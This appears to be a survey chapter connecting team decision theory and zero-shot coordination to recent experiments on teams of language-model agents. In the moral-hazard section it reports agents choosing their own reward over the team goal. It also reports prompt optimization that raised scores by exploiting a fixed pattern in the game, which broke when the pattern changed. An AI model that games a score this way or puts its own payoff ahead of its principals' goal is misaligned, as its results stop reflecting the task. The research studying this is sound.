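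They look for a decision where, once its observation and action are known, the other decisions and the information available at them are irrelevant to the payoffs it affects. Such a decision has a policy that is best whatever policies are used at the other decisions. One can fix that policy, treat the decision as a chance variable, and look for another such decision. If every decision can be settled this way, the LIMID is "soluble" and the resulting strategy is a global maximum. All influence diagrams without forgetting are soluble, since one can start with the last decision and work backwards.

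The starting strategy still matters. The person stuck with two Bs has a soluble problem, but never sees what happens after choosing A. If the first choice starts out random, the second decision may follow either A or B, and the best policy is to repeat the first choice. The person can then change the first choice to A and get 2. Lauritzen and Nilsson therefore start soluble problems from a random strategy and update the decisions from last to first. They point out that two results in an earlier paper by Zhang, Qi and Poole are inaccurate because a deterministic starting strategy can prevent the best policy from being found.

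Random starts don't guarantee the best payoff for a team whose second member can't see the first member's choice. Suppose the payoff is −3 when member 1 chooses B and member 2 chooses A, and the other payoffs stay the same. If member 1 starts by tossing a coin, member 2 expects −0.5 from A and 0.5 from B. Member 2 therefore chooses B, member 1 then does the same, and the team gets 1 instead of 2. If member 1 had updated first, the team would have reached 2.

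### Hardness

In *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, Mauá, De Campos and Zaffalon (2011) prove that finding the best strategy is NP-hard even when the diagram has small treewidth and each variable has a bounded number of values. Treewidth measures how many variables a local computation must handle at once. When it is small, the expected payoff of a given strategy is easy to calculate, so the hard part is choosing policies that work well together.

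Small treewidth also limits how many parents a decision can have, which keeps the policies short enough to write down. This is why these cases are not NEXP-complete like Dec-POMDPs, where a policy may need an entry for every possible history. For LIMIDs with small treewidth and few values per variable, Mauá and colleagues show that an algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the best payoff, in time that grows polynomially with the problem size and the precision required.

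Exact solutions are sometimes practical too. The algorithm in *Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Maua and Campos, 2011) outperformed the best existing method on randomly generated problems with up to 150 variables and $10^{64}$ strategies.

### Was team theory a precursor?

Team theory defined the same optimization problem decades before LIMIDs, but the 2001 paper *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* doesn't show that LIMIDs were derived from it. Lauritzen and Nilsson mention cooperating decision-makers who can't fully share what they know, but none of the 20 works in their reference list is by Marschak, Radner, Witsenhausen, Kuhn or Isbell. Most of the listed works are on influence diagrams, probabilistic networks and Markov decision processes. Lauritzen and Nilsson compare their algorithm to policy iteration, Ronald Howard's method for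 Markov decision processes, and not to the search for person-by-person optimal policies.

Lauritzen and Nilsson's motivation came from farming. They thank Erik Jørgensen for initiating the research and making the pig example more realistic, and a Danish program for informatics in agriculture paid for the work. The closest predecessor they name is a 1994 paper by Zhang, Qi and Poole, which studied the same kind of diagram, under the name "decision networks", for similar reasons.

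The 2001 paper is evidence that limited-memory influence diagrams and team theory share a structure, but it does not show that the diagrams were derived from team theory. Some of the theory's ideas may have reached the paper uncited, through earlier work on influence diagrams. Game theory's influence on the control theorists is easier to trace, because Witsenhausen explicitly related a general model of information to the work of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Kuhn. *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* later stated the connection between influence diagrams and teams directly.

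## Language-model teams whose members hold different facts

A language model answers from what it learned in training and from its context window, the text available to it at that moment. If one agent has a contract in its context and another has the tax rules, neither has access to the other's document, even if both run on the same model. Developers now often divide work among such agents, and in 2026 several research groups tested how well these teams combine the information their members hold.

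### Separate context windows as an information structure

Each agent is a team member whose observation is the text in its context window. Its policy is the rule, usually randomized, that maps this text to a message or an answer. The common payoff is the score of the team's final answer. The team is dynamic because a message changes what other agents observe. Its information is nonclassical because an agent that reads a message has still not seen the document it was based on. If every agent can read every message, the transcript is common information and the documents remain private.

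The messages are in natural language, unlike the signals in the earlier examples. In those examples, a member who saw the number 1 had to know whether its partner was copying the state or reversing it. Language models have already learned the same language, so they don't need to agree in advance on what a message such as "George received $5,012" means.

Nobody computes the best joint policy for such a team. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it can send $10^{160}$ different messages of 32 tokens, so even one member has too many possible actions to list. The members' policies come from their prompts and from training, most of which involves one model at a time. Experiments can therefore measure how well a team performs, but usually not how far it falls short of the best joint policy.

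### What a team loses when its facts are split

In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) turn real documents into team problems. They start from a question with a known answer and look for the facts the answer depends on. A set of facts is "pivotal" if it settles the decision but would not do so with any one fact missing. To find such a set, they take candidate passages from the documents, check that together they support the answer, and then remove them one at a time, keeping a passage only if the answer becomes uncertain without it. In one problem the team has to calculate a payroll tax, and one pivotal fact is a payment of $5,012 to a worker named George.

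With the question and its pivotal facts fixed, the researchers compare three conditions:

- One model receives all the pivotal facts and gives the answer.
- Separate agents receive one fact each. A coordinator, who starts with none of the facts, questions one agent at a time and then gives the answer.
- The same agents receive parts of the original documents instead, and each has to find its fact there.

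Park and colleagues tested eight models on problems from 12 collections of legal, financial, medical and software documents. On average, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the facts were split among agents than when one model had them all. It fell by a further 19.9 points when the agents had to find their facts in documents. The comparison slightly favours the single model, because GPT-5.5 had already solved every problem at least once with all the facts.

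The paper lists three idealizations of earlier theory that TeamGym drops:

- Someone can work out the best joint policy before the team acts.
- Members know what their private information is and can report it directly.
- Limits on reading and writing never keep members from getting or sending what matters.

Team theorists had already dropped part of the first idealization. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the best joint policy can be intractable to compute, and Marschak introduced teams because communication is limited. Dropping the second idealization is a bigger change, because in Marschak and Radner's model a member who observes $y$ knows $y$. An agent with a long document in its context may overlook the one sentence its team needs, and the 19.9-point loss reflects failures of this kind.

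A team's success also depends on how long its messages can be. When GPT-5.5 agents worked on 53 problems about contracts and lawsuits, raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens increased the success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, but raising it to 256 tokens brought no further gain. As in Marschak and Radner's quadratic team, the value of a longer message depends on whether it changes the decision.

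### Who should speak

Park and colleagues also varied how the agents talk. In some versions, the agents speak in a fixed order, choose the next speaker themselves or all speak at once. In others, a coordinator questions one agent at a time or sends everyone the same question. Which method works better depends on which agents know which facts. In the legal problems, when one pivotal fact was common knowledge, letting each speaker choose the next was 3.9 points better than having everyone speak at once. When the team had an extra member with no pivotal fact, it was 9.8 points worse. The teams in these two conditions also differed in size.

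Results on 59 finance problems show one reason. When each agent held one fact, teams scored 17.8 points higher speaking in a fixed order than answering a coordinator's questions. The gap grew to 31.4 points when one agent held all the facts but one. Of the agents with needed facts, 99.2% spoke, but the coordinator asked narrow questions, and an agent with several facts reported only those that answered the question. When Park and colleagues replaced the questions with "It is your turn to contribute", keeping the same speakers in the same order, the increase in the gap disappeared.

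TeamGym's coordinator has to decide what to ask without knowing what kinds of facts an agent holds. Groves and Radner's resource manager did not have this problem, because everyone in that firm knew the payoff function, so it was clear in advance that one number from each plant would be enough.

Too many messages can also hurt. In theory, an additional message never lowers the best payoff, because its reader can ignore it. Park and colleagues tested this on 44 tax problems in which one agent held all the pivotal facts but one and some agents held none. All the agents wrote at once, and a separate model read the messages and gave the answer. The researchers then deleted the messages from agents without pivotal facts and had the model answer again:

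| What the agents without pivotal facts had received | Success with all messages | Success without their messages |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| Parts of the original documents | 21.2% | 68.9% |

The agents who held the facts sent the same messages in both columns. The model that gave the answer therefore had all the information it needed in the second row, but the other messages reduced its success rate from 68.9% to 21.2%. The experiment does not show whether those messages misled the model or just made the transcript too long. It covers only tax problems with this division of facts, so the size of the effect may differ for other teams.

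An agent that hears earlier speakers may combine two facts correctly and save the final decision-maker a step, or it may repeat a predecessor's mistake. In a test with agents based on two Qwen3 models, Park and colleagues added correct combinations of facts to finished transcripts. This raised the success rate by 15 to 18 points when the same Qwen3 model made the final decision, but by only 6 to 8 points when GPT-5.5 did. Accordingly, speaking in turn worked better than speaking all at once when a Qwen3 model decided, but worse when GPT-5.5 did.

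### The collaboration tax

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measure a similar loss on puzzles that one model can solve easily. They cut each puzzle $x$ into two views, $v_1(x)$ and $v_2(x)$, neither of which is enough to find the answer. Two agents receive one view each and talk until one of them submits an answer. If $U$ is the score, $M_i(x)$ is the answer of model $i$ when it sees the whole puzzle, and $\Pi$ is the answer the pair reaches, the tax is

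$$\max_i E\big[U(x, M_i(x))\big] - E\big[U(x, \Pi(v_1(x), v_2(x)))\big].$$

The paper's information-dominance proposition is that the tax can't be negative if the solo answer comes from the best possible policy for the whole puzzle. Whoever sees $x$ can work out both views, simulate the conversation that would follow and give the answer it would lead to. The best solo policy must do at least as well as this simulation. Pooling information never lowers a team's best payoff for the same reason.

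Real models do not follow the best possible policy, so the measured tax can be negative. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than one on constraint-satisfaction puzzles such as seating plans, and so did two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A pair could reconsider an answer several times during the conversation, whereas the solo model could revise its answer only once.

Sun and colleagues ran 11 models from seven providers on 32 kinds of puzzle, 50 times each. The weakest models lost about half their solo score when they worked in pairs, and stronger models lost less. For every model, the loss was largest on spatial puzzles such as mazes, smaller on questions about relations between items, and smallest on constraint puzzles. Many of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 or earlier. If losses continue to shrink as models get stronger, newer models should lose less.

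The paper describes the tax as the loss from decentralization in Marschak's sense, but these puzzles are small enough to allow a much better joint policy. The first agent could copy its entire view into its first message, which would give the second agent everything the solo model has, although it would still need to merge the two halves. Most of the tax therefore comes from how the agents converse rather than from the information structure.

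One conversation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how this can go wrong. The agents had to find a route through a street map of seven by seven squares, and only one of them could see the walls. That agent swapped rows and columns when it reported the walls, so a wall at (3, 1) became one at (1, 3). The agents shared a language but had no shared convention for which coordinate comes first. The partner corrected some coordinates but did not question the list of walls, and they agreed on a route based on the wrong wall positions.

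Sun and colleagues used descriptions of 700 failures to identify four errors that agents tend to make. Agents state things that neither view supports, fail to ask for missing facts, fail to write down a combined picture, and accept an answer without working it out again. At least two of these errors occurred in 67% of the failed conversations. Instructions against all four removed about 38% of the tax (95% confidence interval 24% to 52%). Without the instruction to rework the answer, the other three removed only about 10%.

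When the two agents were different models, the pair's average score was above the midpoint of the two models' own scores but below the stronger model's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and GPT-4.1-nano 0.35, and together they scored 0.73. The main text describes the first two figures as the scores of two copies of the same model working together, but the appendix defines the same quantity as the score of one model with the whole puzzle, so it is unclear which they measure.

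### Do agents act on a common goal?

Work on TeamGym and the collaboration tax assumes that the agents share a goal. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests whether an agent will give up its own reward to help the team. The experiment draws on Holmström's theory of teams whose members can't see each other's effort.

In the two-agent version, each agent has a list of options with visible values. One option is unsafe, but the agent doesn't know which, and the right choice is the most valuable safe one. Before choosing, each agent can either answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35 or give up 0.10 of its reward to learn which of its partner's options is unsafe and then post a warning. Each agent earns 0.15 for making the right choice, and both get another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

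The most valuable option is always the unsafe one in the main version, so suppose that an agent without a warning chooses wrongly. The average reward per agent is then:

| | Partner pays for information | Partner answers the easy question |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent pays for information** | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| **Agent answers the easy question** | 0.20 | 0.35 |

If both agents care only about this average, they can get stuck, like the members at (B, B). The average is highest when both pay for information, but both answering the easy question is also person-by-person optimal. An agent that wants to maximize the average should pay if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that its partner will. An agent that wants to maximize its own reward should pay only if it thinks that chance is more than 90%, because it gets −0.10 if it pays and its partner doesn't.

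In larger teams the agents form a ring, and each can warn only the next one. The team succeeds only if everyone chooses correctly. Malenfant reports these results for four models:

| Model | Agents that pay: team of 2 | Team of 5 | Team of 10 | Team success: team of 2 | Team of 5 | Team of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 87% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 38% | 15% | 78% | 2% | 0% |
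| Muse Spark 1.1 | 48% | 27% | 18% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 37% | 41% | 44% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's agents kept choosing the harder question at every team size. In a team of ten, each agent chose correctly 96% of the time. If their choices were independent, all ten would be right in 66% of cases, close to the 69% observed. Nemotron's agents chose the harder question about as often in large teams as in small ones, but too rarely for a team of ten to succeed. Muse Spark often failed to give a valid answer. Claude Opus 4.8 always followed the rules but chose the easy question more often as teams grew.

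That change does not prove that Claude Opus 4.8 put its own reward first, because doubt about its partners could also deter an agent that wants to maximize the team's average. One missing warning is enough to lose the team reward. If the other nine agents in a team of ten each pay with the same probability, independently of one another, an agent maximizing the team's average should pay only if that probability is above 73%. For an agent that cares about its own reward, the threshold is almost 99%.

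In another experiment, Malenfant removes that doubt by scripting the partner to cooperate, so that paying always secures the team reward, and varies the agent's share of this reward. With a price of 0.10, paying is in the agent's own interest only if its share is at least 45%. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its own gain was just below zero and always paid when it was just above, although paying was better for the team in both cases. Claude Opus 4.8 paid in 46% of the decisions where paying reduced its own reward, and Claude Fable 5 in 98%. All three models answered questions about the payoffs correctly, and they sometimes said that the partner's safety mattered more than their own loss.

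The model that cooperated most reliably in large teams thus also followed its private payoff most closely. It makes a good team member only if its instructions give it the team's goal. Groves's payment schemes for managers address the same problem.

### Training agents as a team

Nobody can compute the best joint policy, so researchers try to improve the agents' policies by reinforcement learning, which makes behavior that leads to higher scores more likely. Park and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on finance problems whose facts were divided among the agents. The agents chose who spoke next and when to stop, and the reward depended only on the final answer. On 40 held-out problems for teams of four, the average score, judged by GPT-5.5, rose from 25.5% to 40.8%. The training problems from the same collection were only for teams of two or three, but training also used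 a second collection that included some problems for teams of four.

Training made the agents better at finishing the task but did not clearly improve how well they shared what they knew. The trained agents talked to more of their teammates. On the held-out problems, the share of teams in which everyone spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%, and more teams reached a final decision. But in the run that Park and colleagues analysed in detail, the share of pivotal facts that appeared in the messages stayed at 63.1%. When GPT-5.5 read the messages and gave the final answer, it did no better with those from trained teams than with those from untrained teams.

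Training on one kind of legal document barely improved a team's score on another. When Park and colleagues trained a coordinator and the other agents together on commercial contracts, the team's score on contract problems rose from 12.0% to 22.4%, though these were the same problems used to pick the best version of the model. On 26 problems about merger agreements, the coordinator questioned every agent in all 26, up from 20 before training, but the team's score only rose from 5.1% to 5.6%.

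A team's score can rise while its members communicate less. Malenfant applied GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score, to Muse Spark 1.1. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of agents that paid for information fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions were for agents to treat the most valuable option as unsafe, which it always was in this version of the game. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant chose the unsafe option independently of the options' values, and to zero when the least valuable option was unsafe.

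To fix this, Malenfant optimizes the instructions on sets of cases that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on the visible values can be right in all of them. With the resulting instructions, Muse Spark's agents always paid for information and succeeded in all three versions of the game.

*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) starts from the Dec-POMDP. Each agent observes a prompt, acts by writing a response of limited length, and follows a policy that depends on its own history. That history must fit in the context window, so an agent in a long task may have to forget part of it, like the decision-makers in a LIMID.

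In the tiger problem, an agent needed to consider both where the tiger was and what its partner would do. The method trains agents to make estimates of both kinds:

1. At each turn, a small neural network receives a structured summary of what the agent can see, including messages from its partner.
2. The network updates an internal memory and passes a list of numbers, called the belief context, to the language model.
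3. During training, the network also learns to predict hidden facts about the task and the kind of action the partner will take. The correct answers come from the environment, which the agents can't see.
4. A central "critic" uses both agents' belief contexts to estimate the team's future reward, which helps to identify the actions that contributed to success.

After training, the critic is no longer needed, and each agent acts on its own history and belief context. As with occupancy states, central planning prepares the agents to act separately. But the belief context is a learned summary, not an exact probability distribution. Chen and colleagues prove that it loses nothing of value if it retains everything that bears on the future reward, but they do not prove that the network learns such a summary.

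They tested the method on six tasks for two agents based on Qwen3-4B. In the tasks with a phone and with files, one agent can only look things up and the other can only make changes. The scores, in percent, are:

| Task | Test problems | One trained agent | Trained team without belief context | Trained team with belief context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources in Minecraft | 7 | 70.1 | 78.4 | 92.8 |
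| Building a bridge in Minecraft | 3 | 30.1 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
| Searching in two languages | 30 | 51.9 | 45.1 | 53.2 |
| Combining text and tables | 15 | 19.7 | 47.6 | 58.5 |
| Operating a phone | 15 | 55.8 | 59.2 | 77.5 |
| Organizing files | 13 | 66.9 | 58.9 | 73.0 |

Without the belief context, the team did worse than a single trained agent on two tasks. In the file task, the agent that makes changes must wait for its partner to find and send the right path, so dividing the work adds a step without saving time. The belief context improved the team's score on every task, most on the phone task, where the agents must track which facts the one making changes still lacks.

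The test sets are small, and the bridge task has only three test maps. The two teams also receive different input, since the network gets a summary designed separately for each task while the other team works from the raw text. Training the network to predict only the hidden facts, or only the partner's actions, gave scores between those of the two teams on every task. Chen and colleagues did not test the summary without either kind of prediction, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the predictions and how much from the better-organized input.

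## Copies of one model that cannot communicate

A developer can run one language model as many separate agents at once. If these copies can't exchange messages, they are a team whose members all have to follow the same policy. Each copy can therefore predict that its partner will do what it would do in the partner's position, or at least will do it with the same probability. Members of other teams have to settle this in advance.

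### Splitting up the work

Suppose two copies each pick one of $n$ tasks, and the team succeeds if they pick different ones. They have identical instructions and observe nothing else. With a deterministic policy, both copies pick the same task and always fail. If the policy picks task $k$ with probability $p_k$, and the copies randomize independently, they succeed with probability

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2.$$

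The copies' chance of success is highest when each is equally likely to choose any task. That chance is $1 - 1/n$, which is 50% with two tasks and 90% with ten. But if their instructions label one copy "agent 1" and the other "agent 2", the same policy can send agent 1 to the first task and agent 2 to the second, so they always succeed.

Copies with different labels can still choose the same task. Suppose two copies need to choose different tasks from a set of two, and each sees only its own serial number, drawn at random from 1 to 100 without repeats. The best policy assigns half the numbers to each task, and the copies then choose different tasks with probability 50/99, barely above the 1/2 they would achieve by tossing coins.

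Copies that can see the result of each attempt and try again can create their own labels. They pick tasks at random until their picks differ, and then each keeps its task. With two tasks, they fail once on average before this happens. From then on their histories differ, so they can act differently even though they follow the same policy.

### Teams whose members must be alike

In *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information*, Sudhakara and Nayyar (2023) study teams whose members all use the same policy, as a company's self-driving cars might. They use the two-task problem to show that such teams may need to randomize. Ordinary teams never need to, because they always have a deterministic optimal joint policy. In this problem, however, the good deterministic joint policies give the members different tasks, so copies can't follow them. Planning from common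 information still works if the coordinator gives every member the same prescription and that prescription can include randomizing.

Acting alike can also help. In the second step of another of Sudhakara and Nayyar's examples, each member has a private random bit and has to guess the other's. The cost is 1 unless both guesses are right. If each copy guesses that its partner's bit equals its own, both are right whenever the bits match, so the expected cost is 0.5. That is lower than the 0.75 expected from random guessing, which Sudhakara and Nayyar give as the minimum for members who haven't seen each other's bits.

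Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, consider two identical taxis. One group of passengers wants to go home and another wants to go to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if both serve the same one. The best common policy is for each taxi to toss a fair coin, which gives an expected payoff of 1.5. A taxi that changes its policy alone can't improve on this, because its partner is still tossing a coin.

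Emmons and colleagues prove that, in general, a common policy is person-by-person optimal if no small change to it raises the payoff. Suppose instead that one member could gain by switching to some action, and let every member shift a small probability $\varepsilon$ to that action. The chance that exactly one member switches is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, while the chance that several do is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the gain from single switches outweighs any loss from several members switching at once, so the small change raises the payoff, which contradicts the assumption.

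The taxis can still gain by changing their probabilities in opposite directions. If one goes home with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, the expected payoff rises to 1.52. Apart from some degenerate cases, a team can improve in this way whenever its best common policy involves randomizing. In between 36% and 60% of randomly generated games, the best common policy that Emmons and colleagues found involved randomizing.

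Members who are free to use different policies sometimes don't need to randomize at all. In *How a group that cannot communicate knows itself by its enemy* (Falco, 2026), a team that cannot communicate faces an opponent who knows its policies. If the losses are squared errors that add up across members, two interchangeable members can replace a shared random policy with two fixed ones, one a standard deviation above the old policy's average action and the other a standard deviation below.

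Copies sometimes do better by all taking the same action than by trying to take on different roles. Emmons and colleagues give an example with ten robots that earn 1 if they all choose A, and slightly more if exactly one chooses B and the other nine choose C. Robots that randomize between B and C achieve this split at most 39% of the time, so they should all choose A.

The restriction to identical policies makes computation harder too. Given a table of payoffs for all combinations of actions, an ordinary team only has to find the largest entry. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues prove in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) that finding an equilibrium with identical policies is in general as hard as finding a point where gradient descent stops. They see no sharp distinction between copies of one agent, a symmetric team and an absent-minded person such as the driver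 who can't tell two exits apart.

### Coordinating with a stranger

Research on zero-shot coordination studies how agents that were prepared separately can work together the first time they meet. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a problem for independent designers, who don't know which games their agents will face but can agree in advance on a learning rule.

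Researchers usually train cooperative agents through self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. The agent often learns conventions that work only with partners from the same training run. Researchers detect these conventions by pairing policies from separate runs, a test called cross-play. Two copies of a finished policy share its conventions, but two copies of a language model that each work out a policy from scratch may not, much like policies from separate training runs.

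In Hu and colleagues' main example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They earn 1 point if they both choose the same one of nine levers, and 0.9 if they both choose the tenth. Each self-play run settles on one of the nine, but separate runs settle on different ones. Strangers who picked among the nine at random would earn 0.11 on average, so both should choose the lever worth 0.9.

People often solve such problems with focal points, which are options that stand out because of their names or associations, such as a famous landmark as a meeting place. The other-play rule deliberately ignores names. It chooses the policy that does best with a partner who follows the same policy after a random relabeling:

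$$\max_{\gamma}\; E_\phi\big[J(\gamma_1, \phi(\gamma_2))\big],$$

where $\phi$ is drawn from all relabelings that leave the game unchanged. Swapping any of the nine equal levers leaves the game unchanged, so a policy that favors one of them usually fails to match its relabeled partner. The tenth lever always keeps its place.

Other-play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries, and it doesn't settle every tie. Suppose two strangers choose between two equal levers twice and happen to match the first time. Staying and switching each work if both players do the same, and no relabeling of the levers turns one rule into the other. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) recasts the task as finding the best algorithm to recommend to players who will face a random game without labels.

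The method in *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) doesn't require a list of symmetries. An agent interprets its partner's past actions as if they came from a fixed policy, such as choosing at random, but plans on the assumption that everyone will act well from now on. If the agent treats an action as random, it can't infer what the partner knew, so it relies only on what the action directly shows. Each combination of starting policy and settings has only one solution, so designers who compute it separately get compatible agents. Repeating the procedure with that solution as the new starting policy adds conventions in a predictable order. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, agents that used no conventions scored 20.92.

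### The Cat and Dog game

In November 2026, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models on nine small coordination games. They analysed one of them, Cat and Dog, in most detail. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a wall and has to guess which it is. Alice can do one of four things:

- turn on a light on Bob's side, at no cost
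- leave the light off, at no cost
- remove the wall, which costs 5
- end the game, for a payoff of 1.

Bob then earns the team 10 for a correct guess and −10 for a wrong one, or declines to guess and earns 0.5.

If the players had agreed that "on" means cat, they would always get 10. It would work equally well if "on" meant dog, so without an agreement the signal is ambiguous. Removing the wall always yields $-5 + 10 = 5$. If Bob always guesses and reads the light correctly with probability $q$, signalling yields

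$$10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10,$$

which is more than 5 only if $q$ is above 0.75. If either convention is equally likely, $q$ is 0.5 and the expected payoff is zero.

Off-belief learning leads Alice to remove the wall. If Bob treats the light as random, a guess scores 0 on average, so Bob declines and the team gets 0.5. Alice does better by ending the game, which gives 1, and best by removing the wall, which gives 5.

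Copies of one model could do better if the model had a stable preference for one convention. Suppose each copy takes "on" to mean cat with probability $r$, whichever role it plays, and chooses independently each time. Two copies then understand each other with probability $r^2 + (1-r)^2$, which is above 0.75 only if $r$ is above about 0.85 or below about 0.15.

### What the models did

Hayler and colleagues had some models choose each action directly after reading a description of the game, and had others write a program that specified what both players would do in every situation. The prompts explained cross-play and asked for policies that would work well with other agents.

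When the models chose actions directly, most pairings of different models scored well below 5. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so the light conveyed nothing. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall, and GPT-5.2 did so about 75% of the time. Two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50, while two copies of Grok averaged −0.75.

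Hayler and colleagues then added an instruction saying that the partner was an identical instance of the same model. With this instruction, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of cases and otherwise turned the light on, whether it saw a cat or a dog. If Bob guesses after such a signal, the expected payoff is zero. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think also became less cautious, removing the wall about half the time when they saw a dog, down from more than 95%. In principle the information should help, since a model can use how it would read the light itself to predict how its copy will read it.

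The models behaved as if a shared convention existed, but their copies did not follow one consistently. A convention has to cover both animals. Turning on the light for a dog means "dog" only if Alice would have left it off for a cat. A model that chooses one action at a time sees only one animal and may choose "on" as the natural signal for either. Copies that see different animals would also have to coordinate, and like Alice and Bob, they can't communicate.

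Gemini 3 Pro did have a stable convention. It used "on" for cat and coordinated with itself, although its written reasoning in one game included the statement that there was no inherent reason to prefer that reading. GPT-5.2, as its partner, took "on" to mean dog. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor model, played more cautiously and scored exactly 5 as Alice with every partner, including itself, in a later test with five games per pairing.

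Models that write programs have to decide what to do for both animals at once. When Hayler and colleagues paired programs that the same model had written separately, the results varied widely:

| Model | Same model | Same model, with principles | Different models | Different models, with principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 5.00 | −1.63 | 4.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.54 | 5.00 | −3.03 | 4.50 |
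| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.33 | 3.50 | 0.68 | 3.94 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −3.33 | 4.25 | 0.26 | 4.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.50 | 5.00 | 1.20 | 4.72 |

GPT-5.2 thus had a fairly stable convention when it wrote programs, but not when it chose single actions. The scores for programs by the same model come from only three pairs per model, so one mismatched pair changes a score a lot. Many programs relied on alphabetical order, which is fragile because translation can change it. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but the German "Katze" comes after "Hund".

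Another of the games resembles the task-splitting problem. Two players choose among five levers for ten rounds and earn a point each time they choose the same lever, but each player sees the levers under its own private numbering. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged 2.27 points when one program controlled both players and 9.18 when the players used separately written programs.

A simple explanation fits these numbers if the players can see each other's last choice. If both players repeat their own last choice, or both copy the other's, they match in later rounds only if they matched in the first, and their expected score is 2. If one repeats and the other copies, they match from the second round on, and their expected score is 9.2. Tewolde and colleagues describe a policy that identical players could use in such games, in which each player repeats or copies with equal probability after a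 mismatch. Its expected score here would be about 8.4.

### More reasoning, and shared principles

More reasoning did not consistently help. In Cat and Dog, raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from low to high cut its average score with a copy from 3.23 to 0.86, because it more often assumed a convention that its partner didn't share. Larger models became more cautious. They removed the wall this often:

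| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is newer and more capable than GPT-5.2 but removed the wall far less often. A lower percentage does not necessarily mean a lower score, because a model that signals could still do well with its copies if its convention is stable.

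A short set of shared principles, which Hayler and colleagues call a coordination-friendly definition, helped more. Under these principles, the model should avoid any signal that it could replace with an equivalent one and any division of roles that it could reverse. With this text in the prompt, copies of GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast that chose actions directly always removed the wall and scored 5. The rate of serious coordination failures fell in five of the nine games for GPT-5.2 and six for Grok.

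The principles also make agents give up conventions that would have worked. As the table of programs shows, the principles roughly halve the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 when each plays with its own copies. In a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, even a wrong guess in the first round can establish what the signals mean. The players can then earn 10 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 80. Without the principles, copies of Grok averaged 95.8 and copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With them, both took the safe 5 in every round, for a total of 50.

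Another game has two players cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. The principles largely prevented collapses among copies of Grok, but Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because each copy often waited for the other to go first.

Hayler and colleagues also had a model search for better principles. The principles it found are about a third as long as the handwritten ones. According to them, agents should prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. They worked better than the handwritten ones for copies of Grok that chose actions directly. When models wrote programs instead, the new principles brought modest gains for pairs of programs by different models. They also helped pairs of programs by the same model, but only when that model was Grok.

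### Newer models that test their programs

Later that month, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favorable conclusion in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. They asked newer models to write a program that would work well with unknown partners, and gave them up to two hours to write it, run it with a copy of itself and revise it. Each run started from a differently worded prompt and had no access to the other runs.

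The table gives the average score when the same policy controls both players, followed by the score when the policies come from separate runs. The first two columns are for agents trained from scratch. Overcooked V2 is a game about sharing a kitchen.

| Game | Self-play training | Other-play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V2, a simple layout | 172, 36 | 149, 47 | 198, 191 | 200, 196 |
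| Overcooked V2, a layout that requires new conventions during play | 194, −30 | 175, −11 | 214, 177 | 231, 218 |
| Yokai, a card game, with nine cards and perfect memory | 7.5, 1.6 | 6.6, 4.8 | 7.5, 7.3 | 7.0, 7.0 |

Programs written by different models also worked well together, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made the best pair. Chirra and colleagues checked whether the models had memorized solutions. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six Overcooked V2 layouts, and the programs also coordinated on two layouts the researchers had just designed. Knowledge the models shared from training may still have helped.

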